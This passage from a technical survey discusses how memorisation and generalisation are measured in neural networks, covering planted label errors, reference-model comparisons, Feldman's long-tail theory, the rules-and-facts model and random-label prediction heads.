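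The held-out value had to be close to zero, for much the same reason that information transfer can't be far above zero on random labels. The planted errors depend only on the true class and chance, so once the class is known, the image gives no further information about the noisy label. The held-out value isn't exactly zero because the information is estimated from a finite sample. As Baygorrea and Gomes acknowledge, the comparison checks that the estimate is well calibrated, not that the term is a valid measure of memorisation.

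Human errors often depend on the image as well. People label a 4 as a 9 when it looks like a 9, and a network can learn what such 4s look like. The memorisation term would then be positive on test images too, and its value on the training images would reflect both stored labels and a real pattern in the errors. Applying the budget to real data also requires the true classes, which someone has to check by hand. The budget counts only wrong labels as memorised, so if a network stores the label of an unusual but correctly labelled 7, the budget counts it as signal.

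In these experiments, the budget added little to a simpler measure, the share of planted errors that the network reproduces. The two rose together during training, with a median rank correlation of 0.993. The budget's main advantage is that it starts from zero, whereas a network reproduces about 10% of the errors by chance when every label is wrong.

Labels that are never correct are not truly random. When Baygorrea and Gomes replaced every label with a wrong class, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below chance, because the network had learned which class to avoid. Its predictions carried about 0.13 bits of information on the true class per test image. With labels drawn at random from all ten classes instead, accuracy was 10.1% and the predictions carried almost no information about the true class.

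### Measuring memorisation against a reference model

Ordinary text has no planted errors, and a language model that gives the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have calculated it or remembered it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate *unintended memorisation*, which is information about a particular dataset, from generalisation, which is information about the process that produced the data. They use a reference model to represent that process. For a text x, a trained model M and a reference model, their estimate of unintended memorisation is

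$$\text{mem}_U(x)=\max\left(0,\ \log_2 p_M(x)-\log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x)\right)$$

This is how many bits shorter M's code for the text is than the reference model's, or zero if it isn't shorter. If the reference model's code is 200 bits long and M's is 150, M has memorised 50 bits of the text.

To measure how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues first trained GPT-style models on data with nothing to generalise from. The data were random strings of 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore takes 11 bits and a string 704, and the correct reference is a uniform guess. The models memorised small sets of strings completely. As the sets grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. The average was 3.51 bits with 16-bit training and 3.83 with 32-bit training, so doubling the precision added only 9%. A model with 6.86 million weights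 stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. These figures are lower limits, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) adapts this method to classifiers. It defines total memorisation as the number of bits needed to encode the training labels with a uniform code, minus the number needed with the trained model. With random labels, small two-layer transformers stored about 0.785 bits per weight, far below the other study's 3.6. The two studies used different models, data and training, so neither figure applies to every network.

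Song and Ye's measure gives only a total, without separating memorised from general information. They use it to study *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data long before it can predict new examples. Their main task is division modulo a prime number. For the prime 113, the training set has 6,328 examples, and a uniform code for the answers takes about 43,300 bits. Total memorisation reaches this figure whether a network has stored every answer or learned to divide. A network's capacity does not show which it will do either. Some small networks had more than enough capacity to store the answers but learned the rule without memorising them first. Song and Ye suggest that this happens when learning the rule is faster than memorising.

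For real text, Morris and colleagues needed a trained model as the reference. They used one of the same size as M, trained on the entire dataset, and an "oracle", the model with the lowest loss on the evaluation data, which could be much larger. The choice of reference affects the result. If a text takes 150 bits to encode under M, 200 under the same-sized reference and 140 under the oracle, M has memorised 50 bits by the first comparison and none by the second. The reference models' training data also included M's training set, so if they memorised some of the same passages, the estimate for M would be too low.

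Morris and colleagues also conclude that models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, dispute this, using an artificial language for which the perfect reference is known. It has 60 words in six categories, and each sentence has six words. A uniform guess takes 35.44 bits per sentence, and perfect knowledge of the grammar reduces this to 20.93, so generalisation alone can save at most 14.51 bits. Any further saving on training sentences must come from memorising them. In all three models tested, the codes for training and held-out sentences shortened together from the start. Later, the two larger models saved more than 14.51 bits per sentence on the training sentences while getting worse on the held-out ones.

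This is clear evidence that a model can generalise before its capacity is full, at least with a simple grammar. But the two groups disagree partly because Morris and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on models trained on datasets of increasing size, whereas Wang and colleagues followed individual models through training.

### Rare examples worth storing

Storing the label of a single training example can also help to predict new ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that on many real datasets a learner has to do this to predict as well as possible. He measures how much a training algorithm memorises example i of a training set S by comparing models trained with and without it:

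$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr_{h\,\text{trained on}\,S}\left[h(x_i)=y_i\right]-\Pr_{h\,\text{trained on}\,S\setminus i}\left[h(x_i)=y_i\right]$$

If 95% of networks trained with a photograph label it correctly, compared with 10% of those trained without it, its score is 0.85.

Feldman argues that most classes contain many subgroups, some of them rare. Suppose a training set of 50,000 animal photographs has only one of an owl seen from behind, and nothing in the other pictures helps a network recognise it. The network can fit this photograph only by storing its label, but once it has, it will probably recognise other owls seen from behind. If such owls make up one in 50,000 of all photographs, storing the label reduces the error rate by 0.002 percentage points. If they make up one in 50 million, the gain is a thousand times smaller. One photograph isn't enough to determine how common such owls are,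 or whether the label is a mistake, so to get the useful labels the network has to store the useless ones too.

The gains add up when there are many rare subgroups. Feldman considers 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the nth most common is 1/n as frequent as the first. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17%, or 8,500, are the only one from their subgroup. Each one the learner gets wrong adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error rate. A learner that guessed their labels from ten classes would get a tenth right and 7,650 wrong, which would add about 7 percentage points. The lowest possible error rate in this example is about 15%.

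The argument doesn't justify storing every error. If a mislabelled photograph belongs to a common subgroup, the other examples have the correct label, and storing the wrong one can do harm. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far these theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on real images. For ImageNet, they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared those trained on a given image with those that weren't, because retraining without each example in turn would have taken millions of runs. About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. These images contributed about 3.4 percentage points to test accuracy, compared with 2.6 for a random selection of the same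 size. As the theory predicts, the high-scoring images were a mixture of unusual and mislabelled examples.

They also found 1,641 pairs in which one memorised training image substantially raised accuracy on one test image. The pairs involved 1,462 test images (2.9% of the test set), and for 1,298 of these only one training image had such an effect. This is more direct evidence than the difference of 0.8 points, because it links individual memorised images to the test images they help with. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples also helps with combinations of their features.

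A stored label that helps classify new owls counts as general information, and information transfer includes it. In Feldman's Zipf example, a coding set of 5,000 would contain about 400 examples from subgroups that appeared only once in training. With ten classes, storing the single training examples could save up to about 1,300 bits in coding those 400. Information transfer is one total, so it wouldn't show how much of the overall saving came from single examples and how much from broader rules.

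### Facts that don't help with new examples

A stored fact can also be useful without helping to predict anything else. For example, a language model may be asked for the capital of France, which no general rule supplies. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies learners that need both rules and facts. In its model, each input is a list of random numbers, and its label is usually the sign of a weighted sum of those numbers, but a fraction ε of the labels are "facts", set to +1 or −1 at random.

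The learner isn't told which labels are facts, so during training the facts are indistinguishable from errors that flip the rule's label with probability ε/2. Only the scoring differs, because Farné and colleagues test the learner on the facts in its training set as well as on new inputs that follow the rule.

A linear classifier can't do well on both tests, because the same weights have to serve the rule and the facts. Kernel methods have more room. In the theory, a kernel's performance depends on two numbers: μ₁, the strength of its linear part, which captures the rule, and μ⋆, the strength of the rest, which can fit individual facts. For training with squared error, the best balance is

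$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star}=\left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right)^{-1/2}$$

If a tenth of the labels are facts, this ratio is about 1.03. At that ratio, the learner recalls every fact and applies the rule as well as any kernel in the theory can with squared error. If μ₁ is relatively larger, the learner must forget some facts to apply the rule equally well. If μ₁ is relatively smaller, it can recall all the facts but applies the rule less well.

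Even the best kernel learns the rule slowly when the data contains facts. With squared-error training and 100 times as many examples, its error on new inputs eventually falls by a factor of 10, whereas an ideal learner's would fall by a factor of 100. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any neural network can match the ideal rate and also remember the facts.

The researchers also tested neural networks on 6,144 CIFAR-10 photographs. The cats and dogs had correct labels, while 1,228 cars were labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. After training a four-layer convolutional network, they froze its features and refitted the output layer with different amounts of regularisation. The version with the lowest error on new cats and dogs still gave every car its assigned label. With the random features of an untrained two-layer network, the best version for cats and dogs gave a substantial share of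 the cars the wrong assigned label. Learning the features therefore reduced the conflict between memorising the cars and classifying new cats and dogs, although the experiment doesn't show that depth was the reason.

Each car's label is worth one bit, so the four-layer network retained 1,228 bits of facts. Information transfer would not count them, because they don't help with new cats and dogs, and new cars would have new random labels. Memorised and general information are harder to separate in language models, because people can ask about a fact in many ways. If the coding set consists of reworded questions about capitals, the answers are still the same, so information transfer would count the stored capitals as general information about that task.

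### Two scores that don't agree

Feldman and Zhang's scores show how much a network depends on each example to get that example right. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) uses random labels to score individual examples in a different way. They train a network on the correct labels but also give each training image a fixed random label, one of 10,000 for CIFAR-100 and one of 100,000 for ImageNet. A separate output layer, the *head*, learns to predict the random labels from the network's final features. Training the head doesn't change those features, so the head can succeed only if they distinguish individual images well. This resembles Hewitt and Liang's control task, with images instead of words.

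For a vision transformer, the head got about 70% of the random ImageNet labels right by the end of training, but it couldn't learn them from the features of an untrained network. The transformer had therefore learned to distinguish individual images, even though it was trained only on correct labels.

On CIFAR-100, Becker and colleagues averaged the head's accuracy on each image over 50 runs. These averages had a correlation of only 0.08 with Feldman and Zhang's scores. Noise can't explain the low correlation, because repeated estimates of the head's accuracy on each image correlated with one another at about 0.9.

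This is because the two scores measure different things. Networks fit nearly all their training labels, so an image's score on Feldman and Zhang's measure is roughly the share of networks that get it wrong when they haven't trained on it. A high score means training on the other images doesn't let the network predict this image's label. The head's accuracy doesn't depend on whether it does, because the random labels are unrelated to the classes.

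An ordinary photograph of an apple, for example, may score close to zero on Feldman and Zhang's measure because the network can learn the same label from hundreds of other apple photographs. Its features could still distinguish it from the others, which would let the head learn its random label. Two nearly identical photographs of an unusual chair would also score low on Feldman and Zhang's measure, even if the network had stored both, because it could learn the label of either one from the other.

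Becker and colleagues conclude that the head measures memorisation, useful or not, while Feldman and Zhang's score in effect measures generalisation. It seems safer to say that the head measures how well the features distinguish images. A network needs such features to store individual labels, but it may have them without using them that way. There is some evidence that these features are connected to memorisation. When Becker and colleagues penalised features that let the head succeed, the network fitted fewer planted errors but still fitted most of the correct labels.

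The penalty also tests Feldman's theory. It raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class. On a version of ImageNet with deliberately rare classes, networks trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. This supports the idea that rare groups depend on stored examples. A simpler explanation for part of the drop on CIFAR-100 is that its test set contains near-duplicates of training images. Becker and colleagues found that the penalty did less harm on a version with the duplicates replaced.

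### Subtracting information transfer from the total

Zhang and colleagues' derivation suggests another way to estimate the memorised part, by subtracting general information from the total. In practice, this would mean subtracting the information transfer from the prequential regret. The result can be badly wrong when the coding set is small. Suppose a network has slowly learned a rule with no exceptions, so that its regret is 3,000 bits, and the coding set has 500 labels in ten classes. If the untrained run does no worse than a uniform guess, the transfer can't exceed 1,661 bits. The subtraction would then count at least 1,339 bits as memorised, although all the information is general.

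With a very large coding set, the transfer can approach its upper bound, the prequential codelength of the training labels minus their codelength under the oracle. If it reaches that bound, subtracting it from the regret leaves

$$\text{regret}-L_{IT}^{\infty}=L_{\text{oracle}}(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})-L_{M}(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})$$

This is how many fewer bits it takes to encode the training labels with the trained model than with the oracle. It is the same as Morris and colleagues' unintended memorisation with the oracle as the reference model, except that they don't allow negative values for individual examples.

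When an experimenter plants the label errors, they know how well the oracle would predict the labels. If 40% of the MNIST labels are wrong, an oracle that recognises every digit needs an average of 2.24 bits per label, or about 134,000 bits for the training set. A network that fits all the labels with high confidence needs almost no bits, so it has memorised about 134,000 bits. For ordinary photographs, nobody knows what the oracle would predict. A researcher would have to use another trained model in its place, and the result would depend on the model chosen, as it does for text.

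Information transfer needs no reference model, but memorisation affects it only when the memorised labels help or harm predictions on new examples. Two networks with the same transfer may therefore have memorised very different amounts. One may have learned a modest rule and memorised nothing, while the other learned a better rule but lost some of the benefit by memorising errors and becoming overconfident.
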